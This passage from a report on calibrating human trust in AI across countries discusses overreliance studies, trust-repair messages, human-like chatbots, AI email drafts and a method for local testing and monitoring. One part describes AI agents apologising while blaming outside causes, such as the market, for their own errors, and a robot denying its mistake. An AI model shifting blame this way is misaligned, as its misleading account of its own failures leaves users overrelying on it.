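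In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied how people respond to advice from several AIs. They recruited 348 people through the Japanese platform Lancers and ran the experiment in Japanese. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend and whether someone would want a second date. They first answered alone, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

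With three AIs, participants responded very differently depending on whether the advice was unanimous. The figures below are the two reliance ratios from Schemmer and colleagues, applied to the majority's advice:

| Task | Kept a right answer against wrong advice: unanimous | Kept a right answer: one AI dissented | Moved to right advice: unanimous | Moved to right advice: one AI dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
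| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

Participants overrelied less and underrelied more when one AI dissented. When they had initially disagreed with the majority, their final answers were correct slightly less often if one AI dissented (51% against 57% in the income task). The researchers didn't assign the disagreements at random, and the AIs probably agreed more often on easy cases, which could explain part of the pattern.

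The study had no Western comparison group, so it can't show that Japanese users are especially responsive to unanimous advice. Its materials may also have affected the results. The incomes came from an American census around 1994 and the defendants from Florida, so Japanese participants had little local knowledge to check the AIs' advice against.

In the table below, an effect "held" only if a comparable test in another population found it too.

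| Intervention | Where tested | Whether the effect held |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first or slowing down | United States; Spain; Spanish speakers from several countries | Unclear: less overreliance in the United States, no measurable gain in final decisions in Spanish |
| Confidence as a number | First-language English speakers, country unknown | Not tested elsewhere by Li and colleagues; the display helped less when the number was wrong |
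| Confidence in words | United States; bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese | Partly: uncertain wording was a weaker warning in Japanese |
| Internalist or externalist explanations | Interviews about explanations in rural India, with no comparison of the two kinds | Unknown |
| Cues when trust looks wrong | Online drone task, country unknown | Unknown: improved trust and performance in one experiment |
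| Practice with feedback | Students in Osaka | Worked there, but without a matching test in another country |
| Trust calibration for doctors | One university in Japan | No significant improvement in accuracy |
| A dissenting AI | Lancers members, in Japanese | Less overreliance but more underreliance; no comparison group elsewhere |

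## Check the effects of apologies, human-like design and style

People in different countries rate machines differently, but researchers have so far found few clear differences in how an apology, a friendly manner or a polite style affects them. One might have expected culture to matter more for these treatments than for a confidence figure or a 30-second wait, because they depend on social conventions, which differ between countries.

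### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

Suppose the Indonesian hospital's AI misses a fracture, and the nurse who finds out stops trusting it. The hospital could have the software display a message to win back her trust. Researchers usually test four kinds of message. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots who goof* gives the wording from an experiment in which a robot fetched the wrong box:

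| Strategy | Message | How it might restore trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" | Encourages forgiveness |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong" | Moves the blame elsewhere |
| Explanation | "I see that was the wrong serial number" | Informs the person about the error |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box" | Raises expectations of future behaviour |

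*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that apologies are the most widely used trust repair strategy and that the theory linking each strategy to trust is still incomplete.

In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises as ways to repair trust. In their experiment, also described in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and responded to them with one of these strategies. No strategy fully restored the robot's overall trustworthiness, or people's belief in its ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises were about equally good at restoring the belief that it meant well, while denials did worst on every measure.

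The participants' doubts about the robot's ability seem reasonable. A robot that has picked the wrong box three times is less reliable than it first appeared, and apologizing doesn't make it more reliable.

Esterwood and Robert later combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared repair messages with no message. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small. Esterwood calls it "so small that it's not practically meaningful" in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025). Either these messages do little for anyone, or they increase some people's trust and reduce others'. Designing for cultural differences would be worthwhile only in the second case.

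*Robot Broken Promise?* (2023) found that people trusted a robot significantly less when it broke a promise than when it offered a general apology.

Restoring trust is also different from calibrating it. After the missed fracture, the nurse might ignore the AI's next ten correct results, much as people in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies abandoned a model after seeing its errors. A message that restored her trust would then reduce underreliance. But if the AI regularly misses that kind of fracture, the same message would increase overreliance. Explaining which fractures the AI tends to miss could help in both cases, because she would know when to check.

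### What an apology means in Japan and the United States

The main reason to expect cultural differences comes from research on apologies between people. Maddux, Kim and colleagues (2011) argue in *Cultural Differences in the Function and Meaning of Apologies* that Americans hear an apology as accepting personal blame, while Japanese people, who more often attribute events to groups and circumstances, hear it as a general expression of regret.

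Their survey of 38 American and 40 Japanese students, all women, fits this account. The Japanese students reported apologizing an average of 11 times in the past week, compared with 4.5 for the Americans. A few very frequent apologizers could explain much of that gap, since the standard deviations are larger than the averages. On a scale from 1 to 7, the Japanese students also rated themselves more likely to apologize for something a co-worker did (4.2 against 3.4), while the Americans agreed more strongly that apologizing lets a person regain their dignity (4.47 against 3.27).

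Maddux and colleagues then ran an experiment with 102 American and 103 Japanese students. Participants watched an accountant's job interview and learned that she had filed an incorrect tax return in her previous job. She had either not known the rules (a failure of competence) or done it deliberately (a failure of integrity). In both versions she accepted responsibility, apologized and said it would not happen again.

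| Average rating | Competence: Japan | Competence: US | Integrity: Japan | Integrity: US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take a risk on her | 3.28 | 3.07 | 3.46 | 2.83 |
| Responsibility they would give her | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.61 | 3.07 |
| Belief in her integrity | 4.78 | 5.22 | 3.39 | 3.20 |

Japanese students were clearly more willing than Americans to take a risk on her and give her responsibility when she had deliberately filed the wrong return. None of the differences between the countries was significant when she hadn't known the rules. The paper's abstract says apologies for competence failures worked somewhat better on Americans, but the Japanese averages were slightly higher on the first two measures.

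A more serious problem is that every participant saw an apology. The experiment therefore measured how much people trusted the accountant after she apologized, not how much the apology helped. Japanese students might have been just as willing to give her responsibility if she had not apologized. To find out, the researchers would have needed a group in each country that saw no apology.

The researchers also excluded people who misidentified the type of violation or the official verdict on it. This removed up to 26 of the 103 Japanese students but at most 9 of the 102 Americans, so the remaining groups may differ because of the exclusions.

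Even taken at face value, the experiment gives little reason to expect Americans and Japanese to respond differently when an AI apologizes for an ordinary mistake. A missed fracture is a failure of competence, and Maddux and colleagues found no clear gap between the two groups for such failures. Their result for failures of integrity might matter for a shopping assistant that hid its commission on the products it recommended.

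These studies are also unusual because they include Japan. *Honor Culture, Image Concerns, and Apologies* notes that research on why people apologize or refuse to has mostly covered Western settings.

### Apologies from machines

An AI's apology can accept the blame (an *internal* attribution) or place it elsewhere (an *external* one). For example, an investment program could apologize for misjudging a stock or for losses caused by an unexpected turn in the market.

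*How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (2021) tested apologies from human-like and machine-like AI advisors in an investment game. The AI advised 193 people on 40 choices, gave some bad advice and then apologized. Accepting the blame restored trust better when the AI was human-like, while blaming something else worked better when it was machine-like. This finding could help in designing apologies, but a machine that blames the market for its own error would encourage people to rely on it too much.

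The paper comes from a Korean university, but that doesn't show where the participants lived. The experiment also compared types of agent rather than countries, so it can't show whether the pattern is specific to one population.

Another possible explanation for the Japanese results, suggested by Maddux and colleagues, is that Japanese people may forgive more readily because they more often believe that people can change. *I believe AI can learn from the error or can it not* (2023) tested a related belief in a similar game with 150 people, varying whether participants believed that an AI can improve. Trust fell less after an error among those who believed it could. But trust recovered most among those who believed the AI could not improve and saw it blame something else, though they may have had more trust to recover. Believing that an AI can improve therefore seems to reduce the loss of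 trust after an error, but that does not mean it makes an apology work better.

*But You Shouldn't Blame Me* (Zhang and Lee, 2025) compared how 330 Americans and 368 South Koreans reacted to a robot's logic, semantic and syntax failures. The robot either apologized and took the blame, apologized and blamed something else, denied the failure, or made no attempt to repair trust.

The failures themselves had a more negative effect on the Korean participants, which Zhang and Lee had not expected, but the repairs had similar results overall in the two countries. The main exception was syntax failures, where Koreans responded significantly better to an apology that accepted blame than to a denial. This result compares responses within Korea, so it doesn't by itself show that the countries differ.

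Research on how people repair trust with one another suggested that apologies blaming something else would work better for Koreans than for Americans, but they didn't when a robot apologized. This is the most direct evidence available against assuming that cultural differences in how people treat each other carry over to machines.

"Similar" is a weak conclusion, though. If each participant saw only one of the four responses, each group had about 80 to 90 people per country. A study of that size could easily miss a moderate difference between the countries, although repeated answers from the same people would help somewhat. The Americans averaged 2.3 observations each and the Koreans 2.8, so more American answers may have been missing or excluded. Zhang had already written a master's thesis on the same subject in Oklahoma, *Sorry, It Was My Fault* (Zhang, 2021). If the American data come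 from that thesis, the two samples were also recruited at different times.

### Human-like chatbots in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* covers many more countries. Robin Schimmelpfennig, who also led the critique of Many Labs 2, and three Google researchers studied *anthropomorphism*, the tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things.

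In their first study, 1,100 people in ten countries (200 in the United States and 100 in each of the others) chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own language, about everyday subjects such as food. About 68% rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious. But when participants described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They mostly talked about how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Being asked about consciousness may therefore explain much of the 75% figure.

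The countries fell into two groups on a scale from 1 (machine-like) to 5 (humanlike). Ratings averaged 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Ratings tended to rise with cultural distance from the United States, but with only ten countries the correlation (r = 0.52) could be due to chance.

The large gap between the groups is a difference in rating levels. People in the first six countries may favour the high end of rating scales, and the chatbot may have written differently in Hindi or Arabic than in German. Neither possibility shows what happens when a designer makes a chatbot more human-like.

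The second study tested that with 2,400 people, 400 in each of the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers varied two things:

- **Design characteristics:** the more human version had a name and a human emoji, used informal language and varied its speed and the length of its replies. The other version had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral tone.
- **Conversational sociability:** the more human version was warm, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other version kept to facts and the task.

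Each participant got one of the four combinations of design and sociability. Making both features more human raised the "humanlike" rating by 0.386 points (95% confidence interval 0.251 to 0.522). Changing only the design raised it by 0.204 and changing only the sociability by 0.181, so the combined effect was about the sum of the two. Participants sent more messages to the more human chatbot (d = 0.25) but did not rate it as more intelligent or competent.

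The researchers used a game to measure trust through behaviour. Each participant had 100 points, worth real money, and could send some to the chatbot. The amount sent was tripled, and the chatbot then decided how much to return. For example, a participant who sends 40 points keeps 60, and the chatbot receives 120. The participant finishes with 110 points if the chatbot returns 50, but only 60 if it returns nothing.

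People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like chatbots (d = 0.002). The sample was large enough to rule out an average difference of 0.20 standard deviations.

That finding applies to trust in the chatbot's generosity. The researchers had told participants that the chatbot would try to maximize its own points, which gave them a good reason to send it few, however friendly it seemed. The study did not test whether participants would follow the chatbot's advice or question it when it was wrong. A warm manner could have no effect on how many points people send and still make a patient less likely to question a wrong diagnosis.

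### Do the effects depend on culture?

The paper's abstract describes the effects as "culturally contingent". In Brazil, human-like design raised engagement, self-reported trust and the tendency to see the chatbot as a friend. In Japan, the version with human-like design but low sociability lowered self-reported trust, willingness to use the chatbot again and the tendency to see it as a friend.

The paper also calls these country results exploratory and says they don't support definitive conclusions about individual countries. That caution is right, but the abstract doesn't reflect it. With only about 100 people per condition in each country, the study could easily have missed small effects within a country and even moderate differences between countries.

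The researchers also made 108 country estimates (6 countries × 3 human-like versions × 6 outcomes). If none of the effects were real, about five estimates would still be statistically significant at the 0.05 level (0.05 × 108 = 5.4).

A significant rise in one country and a significant fall in another are stronger evidence that the countries differ than a significant result in only one. Suppose the Brazilian rise and the Japanese fall in trust occurred with the same version of the chatbot, and each was just significant, at 1.96 standard errors from zero. The two estimates would be 3.92 standard errors apart, but the standard error of their difference is √2 times larger, so the gap would be 3.92 ÷ √2, or about 2.8 standard errors. If the countries did not truly differ, a gap that large would occur only about 0.6% of the time in a single planned comparison.

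Nobody planned the comparison between Brazil and Japan in advance. Six countries make 15 pairs, so with three versions and six outcomes there are 270 possible comparisons. Chance alone would be expected to produce one or two gaps as large as the one between Brazil and Japan. The paper estimates the effects separately for each country. It would be better to test whether they vary across all six, and then repeat the comparison between Brazil and Japan with new participants.

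It is also unclear whether human-likeness caused the Japanese result. According to the abstract, the more human versions raised anthropomorphism in all the countries sampled. In the results, however, the version with both human features significantly raised the "humanlike" rating only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, and not in Japan, India or Egypt. If Japanese participants didn't see the chatbot as more human, they may have disliked something else about it, such as the emojis or the uneven reply speed.

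The paper's explanation is that people familiar with human-like machines may have higher expectations and notice when one seems inauthentic. This may be true, but the introduction suggests that Japanese religious traditions could make people *more* open to human-like AI. An account of Japanese culture that can explain either result doesn't help a designer predict how Japanese users will respond to a new system.

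Two other details weaken the comparison. Because of an upload error, the researchers never formally registered their plan for the second study. They also excluded 1,212 people, a third of everyone who took part, leaving 2,400. The exclusions could have changed the samples in different ways across countries, and some depended on answers people gave after talking to the chatbot.

Culture may still matter. The overall result in the trust game is an average over six countries, so opposite effects in different countries could cancel out. The Brazilian and Japanese results are good reasons to run a larger experiment, but a company shouldn't yet give its Brazilian users a friendlier chatbot because of them.

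### Familiar style in email drafts

Style is a subtler social cue than a name or an apology. In *Cultural Differences Between Japan and the United States in Uses of "Apology" and "Thank You"*, Japanese participants were more likely to apologize when writing emails to ask for a favour, while Americans were more likely to give thanks. An AI that drafts everyone's emails in one style will therefore suit some users better than others.

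*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* tested how people respond to drafts in a familiar or unfamiliar style. Employed adults in Japan and the United States, all recruited on Prolific, each wrote three emails to an imaginary boss in their own language. They wrote the first alone. For the other two, they could click a button to see an AI draft, which was high-context (indirect and apologetic) for one email and low-context (direct) for the other. The researchers measured reliance as follows:

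reliance = words kept from the draft ÷ words in the final email

The Japanese participants supplied 9.6% of the final words themselves when the drafts were in the familiar high-context style and 13.1% when they were in the unfamiliar low-context style (the scores of 0.904 and 0.869 mentioned earlier). The Americans supplied about 6% with either style.

Familiarity may not fully explain the Japanese result. The researchers chose drafts that differed as much as possible in style, and at least one of the low-context drafts was originally in English. Native speakers corrected unnatural phrases, but Japanese participants may still have edited some drafts because the wording read like a translation. The drafts also differed in content. In one scenario, the low-context draft asked for leave from Wednesday to Friday and the high-context one from Thursday evening to Sunday.

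The experiment also doesn't establish that Japanese users are more sensitive to style than Americans, because the researchers tested the effect on reliance separately in each group.

The researchers also found that drafts in an unfamiliar style changed people's writing more. They counted markers of high-context style, such as apologies and polite requests, per 100 words and compared the results with emails participants wrote alone. Americans used 4.90 more markers after seeing a high-context draft, but their use changed by only 0.53 after a low-context one. Japanese participants used 3.70 fewer after a low-context draft, and their use changed by 0.23 after a high-context one.

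This pattern would appear even if everyone simply accepted the draft, so it need not mean that unfamiliar drafts are more persuasive. Suppose a high-context draft has 9 markers per 100 words. A person who normally uses 3 will change by 6 if she sends it unedited, and one who normally uses 8 will change by only 1. In the paper's statistical model, each additional marker in a person's unaided email went with a change that was 0.93 lower, close to the 1.00 we would expect if final emails took on the draft's style regardless of how the person usually writes.

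The countries differed most clearly in whether participants used the AI at all. Of the Japanese participants, 86 of 89 (96.6%) opened both drafts, compared with 89 of 139 Americans (64.0%). Some Americans who opened neither draft said they wanted the email to sound like them or didn't trust AI with delicate matters.

The researchers analyzed only people who had opened both drafts, which leaves out many of the Americans most reluctant to use AI. Among those analyzed, the Americans kept more of the drafts than the Japanese did (about 0.94 on average, against 0.89). But if we count an unopened draft as zero reliance, the American average falls to between 0.6 and 0.7, while the Japanese average stays above 0.85. A company that looked only at how people edit its drafts would conclude that Americans rely on them more, even though a third of its American users might not be opening them.

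## Decide what to carry over and what to test before deploying an AI system in many countries

The most widely used AI products now reach far beyond the populations that most trust-calibration experiments sampled. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. A month later, Alphabet announced that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

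Many of these people are recent users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) reports that Prabhjeet Singh, OpenAI's managing director for India, said in November that India had more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country and twice as many as in January. If so, at least half of India's weekly users were not in January's count. Southern's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (2026) reports that most active users now use languages other than English and that growth is fastest in Africa and Asia. Its data, from OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), cover individual plans but not company accounts.

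Microsoft estimated that 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 16.2% in the Global South and 33.0% in the United States, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap between countries in the same region can be much wider. Singapore was at 64.3% and Thailand at 13.4%, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026), so a company that treats Southeast Asia as one population would combine places with very different exposure to AI.

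These figures are rough. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft derives them from activity on its own platforms and uses the regional average for countries where it has too little data, including much of sub-Saharan Africa. In *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, Mollins, Descubes and colleagues (2026) instead counted visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and estimated 63% of Singapore's population, close to Microsoft's figure. This agreement supports the Singapore figure, but web traffic is also hard to estimate for small countries.

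A company, or the Indonesian hospital group, can get from a published finding to a decision in five steps:

1. State the finding that the design depends on.
2. Name the characteristics of people and settings that are likely to change it.
3. Compare the studied population with the target population on those characteristics.
4. Carry the finding over, adjust it or test it again.
5. Monitor errors and reliance after release.

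### State the finding and compare the populations

"Warnings reduce overreliance" is too vague to apply in another country. A usable version of the invented hospital finding would be: "A one-line English warning beside each AI diagnosis, shown to American panel members on a computer, lowered acceptance of wrong diagnoses from 40% to 20% and raised rejection of right ones by at most 2 percentage points." Papers often leave out the effect on right diagnoses. If this one did, the hospital group can't tell whether the warning improved calibration or just made people warier of every AI diagnosis.

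The group should also ask what would happen if the warning had no effect on its nurses. Not much would happen if a radiologist reads every scan anyway, but if the warning is the only safeguard at night, the whole design depends on it.

The list of effect modifiers can be short. This warning works by making people check, so the characteristics that matter most are those that make checking possible. Religion and age belong on the list only if someone can explain how they would change the warning's effect. For the hospital group, the comparison might look like this:

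| Possible modifier | American panel | Nurses | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to check | As long as they like | Perhaps a minute per patient | Observe a few shifts |
| Someone to ask | A search engine | A radiologist by day, nobody at night | Staff rosters |
| Experience with AI | Mostly frequent users | Unknown | A short questionnaire |
| Language of the warning | First language | Indonesian, which may be a second language | Ask nurses to put the warning in their own words |
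| Skill at the task | Untrained | Trained | Score nurses on past cases without AI |

Most of these answers take a few days' work to collect, and a group that has them may already be able to rule out carrying the result over, at least to night shifts.

### The system changes with the place

The AI may also perform differently in the new country. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on exam questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages (GPT-5 system card, 2025). The model got about 91% right in Indonesian and about 81% in Yoruba, so it was wrong roughly twice as often in Yoruba. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, and results on exam questions may not carry over to medical advice, but a company can't assume that an error rate measured in English holds in every language it supports. How a model words its confidence also varies by language, so a company can't assume that stays the same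 either.

Poor performance in local languages may already be keeping people from using AI. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower adoption in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where the main languages have little digital text for AI to learn from, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Microsoft (2026) also attributes part of Asia's faster adoption in early 2026 to better AI in Asian languages. Both are correlations across countries and could have other causes. If they reflect quality, the people who use AI in such countries today may be those who can work in English, and a study of current users would miss people who start using AI once it works better in their own language.

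Price also affects which model people use. Rijo reports that since October 9, 2026, free Gemini accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite, the lightest of the three models they used to include. Where fewer people can afford a subscription, more users will have the weaker model, and an experiment on the paid one won't reflect their experience.

A different interface can also remove the intervention that a study tested. For example, a confidence figure displayed beside an answer doesn't help someone who only hears the answer. This could affect OpenAI's next Indian users, whom Singh expects to depend on Hindi and regional languages, voice and cheap Android phones, according to *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026).

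The mix of tasks also changes over time. Writing fell from 34% of ChatGPT requests in July 2024 to 21%, and practical advice is now the most common use, at 28.1% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). A finding about how people edit drafts therefore applies to a smaller share of ChatGPT use than it did in July 2024.

### Count the accepted errors

To see how much each difference matters, a company can multiply three numbers:

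accepted errors = answers × share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that people accept

Suppose a system gives a million answers in its home country, 5% of them are wrong and users accept 60% of the wrong ones. That makes 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 30,000 accepted errors. The other rows of this table, also invented, show what could happen elsewhere:

| Country | Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted errors per million answers |
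|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 5% | 60% | 30,000 |
| More trusting users | 5% | 75% | 37,500 |
| Less accurate system | 10% | 60% | 60,000 |
| Both | 10% | 75% | 75,000 |

Raising acceptance by 15 percentage points adds 7,500 accepted errors, while doubling the error rate adds 30,000. A company that spent its whole budget studying cultural differences in trust could miss the larger problem of a higher error rate, which its engineers could find by checking answers in the local language.

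An interface change is also unlikely to make up for a doubled error rate. Users' acceptance of wrong answers would have to fall from 60% to 30% to bring the number of accepted errors back to 30,000. In the American experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing cut acceptance of wrong advice by a quarter. The same reduction here would still leave 45,000 accepted errors.

The formula treats the two rates as independent, which they may not be. People who keep running into mistakes may become more careful. But a system that is weak in a language may also produce errors that its users can't easily check, because fewer sources exist in that language.

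Rejecting right answers also does harm. Suppose a warning brings acceptance of wrong answers in the second country back down from 75% to 60%, preventing 7,500 accepted errors, but also makes users reject one more right answer in every hundred. With 950,000 right answers, that is 9,500 more rejected. The warning is then worth having only if accepting an error does at least 1.27 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer (9,500 ÷ 7,500), which is probably true for a drug dose but may not be for a restaurant recommendation.

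### Carry over, adjust or test again

Carrying the finding over makes sense when the two populations are similar on the factors that change the effect, or when studies have found effects of similar size in groups that differ on those factors. It is also easier to defend when mistakes have minor consequences and the company can reverse the design quickly.

If the decision was wrong, users who got the warning will accept wrong answers about as often as those who didn't. The company can detect this only if some users don't get the warning. Once everybody has it, an acceptance rate of 60% could mean that the warning lowered the rate from 75% or that the rate was always 60%. Releasing the warning in some randomly chosen hospitals a month before the others would provide the comparison without withholding the warning from anyone for long.

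**Adjusting the finding** is reasonable when the original experiment reported effects for separate groups, such as frequent and first-time AI users, and the target population has the same groups in different proportions. If the adjusted prediction is wrong, the company can compare results by group to find out why. If frequent and first-time users each respond as predicted but the overall effect differs from the prediction, the company used the wrong proportions. If first-time users in Jakarta respond differently from first-time users in Ohio, something else is changing the effect and the company needs a new test.

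**Testing again** is the best choice when the original study excluded an important group, when translation or voice has changed the treatment, or when accepting a wrong answer could lead to injury. The new test may prove unnecessary, and the only sign of that is a local result that matches the American one after months of delay. It is more worrying if users accept more wrong answers after release than they did in the study, which would suggest that participants were more careful because they knew they were being tested.

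A rough calculation can help with the choice. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the warning won't work in the new country, that users would then accept 7,500 more errors a month, and that each error costs $5 on average. The expected loss is 0.2 × 7,500 × $5 = $7,500 a month. A $20,000 study would pay for itself in about three months if the company would act on the result and would not have noticed the problem anyway. The 20% is a guess, but writing it down lets colleagues challenge it.

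### A small local study

The hospital group's main advantage over most researchers is that it employs its target population. It can draw nurses at random from staff lists at several hospitals, including night staff and nurses who wouldn't normally volunteer for a study, and pay them for their time or let them take part during working hours. It should promise that supervisors won't see individual results, because otherwise the nurses may give whatever answer they think the hospital wants.

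Nurses should help write the warning in Indonesian so that it reads like something a colleague would say. Before the study starts, about ten other nurses can read it and explain in their own words what they are supposed to do.

Each participant might then judge 24 past cases with known outcomes, with the AI's advice wrong in four. The errors should be of the kinds the system makes and about as difficult. One wrong answer in six is more than most deployed systems produce, and frequent errors may make nurses more cautious. So the acceptance rate will be a better guide to the warning's effect than to how often nurses accept errors at work. Planted errors should never appear in actual patient care, and nurses should learn the right answers afterwards.

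Half of the nurses would see the AI's advice with the warning, and the other half, the control arm, would see the same advice without it. The main measure would be the action each nurse chooses, such as sending the patient home or calling a doctor, recorded separately for right and wrong advice. A trust rating is optional and can come at the end.

A small third group of nurses should judge the cases without the AI. If they make the AI's mistake in 20% of the planted cases and the control arm makes it in 60%, the AI's advice accounts for about 40 percentage points. The usual alternative is to ask everyone for an answer before showing the advice, but that is itself a calibration intervention and could hide the warning's effect.

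Nurses on the same ward talk to each other, so the group may prefer to assign whole wards to one arm or the other. That requires more people, because nurses on one ward tend to behave alike:

people needed = people needed with individual assignment × (1 + (nurses per ward − 1) × similarity)

Similarity here is the correlation between two nurses on the same ward. With 20 nurses per ward and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + (19 × 0.05), or 1.95, so detecting a small effect requires about 765 nurses per arm instead of 392. A group that can't recruit that many could assign nurses individually and have them all take part in the same week, before they tell each other about the study.

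The group should decide in advance what it will do with each result, because otherwise it could treat almost any result as a reason to go ahead. For example, it might keep the warning if acceptance of wrong advice falls by at least 10 points and rejection of right advice rises by no more than 2.

### Language models as stand-ins for participants

One inexpensive shortcut is to have a language model answer a thousand times as an Indonesian nurse would. This works for some purposes. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the effects in 70 survey experiments on Americans. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects.

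That success was in the United States, where researchers least need simulated participants. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, asked GPT the questions from the World Values Survey and compared its answers with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people (r = −0.70). Simulated participants could therefore reproduce the bias that a local study is supposed to correct.

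Telling the model whom to imitate may not solve this. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) found that models asked to speak as members of a demographic group often sounded more like outsiders imagining that group than like its members. Their answers also varied less than those of real people. Simulated answers from Indonesian nurses could therefore reflect how outsiders imagine these nurses and understate how much the nurses differ from one another.

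All of these studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may imitate people better. But overreliance is especially hard to simulate. A nurse accepts a wrong diagnosis because she is tired, busy or unsure. If the model simulating her can identify the right diagnosis, how often it accepts a wrong one will depend on how well it imitates someone who can't.

The hospital group could check a simulation by having it predict the result of an unpublished local study, since a published one might be in the model's training data. Until the simulation passes several such checks on similar people, it is best used only for preparation, such as finding ambiguous questions or drafting cases for nurses to correct.

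### Monitor errors and reliance after release

Most companies can see how often users accept an AI's answers but not which answers were wrong. That overall rate is nearly useless for spotting overreliance. Suppose users in every country in the earlier table accept 90% of right answers:

| Country | Accepted errors per million answers | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 30,000 | 88.5% |
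| More trusting users | 37,500 | 89.25% |
| Less accurate system | 60,000 | 87.0% |

In the third country, accepted errors have doubled, but the overall acceptance rate has fallen. Someone who looked only at that rate would conclude that users there were slightly more careful than users at home.

The company needs local experts to check a random sample of answers and identify the wrong ones. If the error rate is 5%, about 3,000 checked answers per country would contain 150 wrong ones. That is enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 75% in how often users accept them, and more than enough to notice a doubled error rate. The experts shouldn't know whether the user accepted the answer, since that could influence their verdict. The company should repeat the check after any major change to the model, because a new version may be better in English and worse in Indonesian.

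Some field evidence from clinics in Nairobi is encouraging. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool that the Kenyan company Penda Health had built with an OpenAI model. The tool reviews a clinician's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal, interrupting only for the most serious concerns. The study covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

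The result measures whether real care improved, which laboratory experiments can't do. It doesn't measure the rate of overreliance, because total errors would still fall if the tool's wrong alerts caused a few new errors but the tool prevented many more. The design may help limit those new errors, since clinicians form their own view before the tool comments on it.

Korom and colleagues also report that the benefit required an active effort to get clinicians to use the tool. The share of visits that ended with a red alert still unresolved dropped to about 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who couldn't. A hospital group could track the same measure cheaply. But a drop is an improvement only if the alerts are right, so the group would also need to check a sample of them.

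Penda Health's clinics are in one city, and OpenAI staff took part in the research. The study is good evidence that such a tool can help in a lower-income country when a local organization adapts it to its own workflow. It is much weaker evidence about a general chatbot that patients in the same city use on their own.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 9 requires providers to consider the likely setting and the knowledge, experience, education and training they can expect of the organizations that use the system. Several of these factors could plausibly change the size of the effects found in studies of trust calibration. Article 26 requires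 the organizations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act as adopted applied these duties from August 2, 2026, and from August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to December 2, 2027 at the latest and the second to August 2, 2028 at the latest. Companies should check their deadline in the version of the Act now in force, because older guides give the original dates.

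Awareness is a weak requirement, since wrong advice misled even the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and they want technical standards to draw on the research. These articles of the Act don't require companies to show that users in each country catch errors.

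The Act also covers only systems sold in the EU or whose output is used there, so it does not protect patients at a hospital in Jakarta. But if the hospital's supplier sells the same product in the EU, the supplier will have to prepare instructions and oversight measures for customers there, and the hospital can ask for them before signing a contract.

### One design or several

A reason to adapt a design to each country is that the same design can protect people unequally. For example, a warning in English doesn't help people who can't read English. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing economies adapt affordable, task-specific AI to local languages and needs. It focuses on productivity rather than trust, but a narrow tool in the local language is also easier to check for errors.

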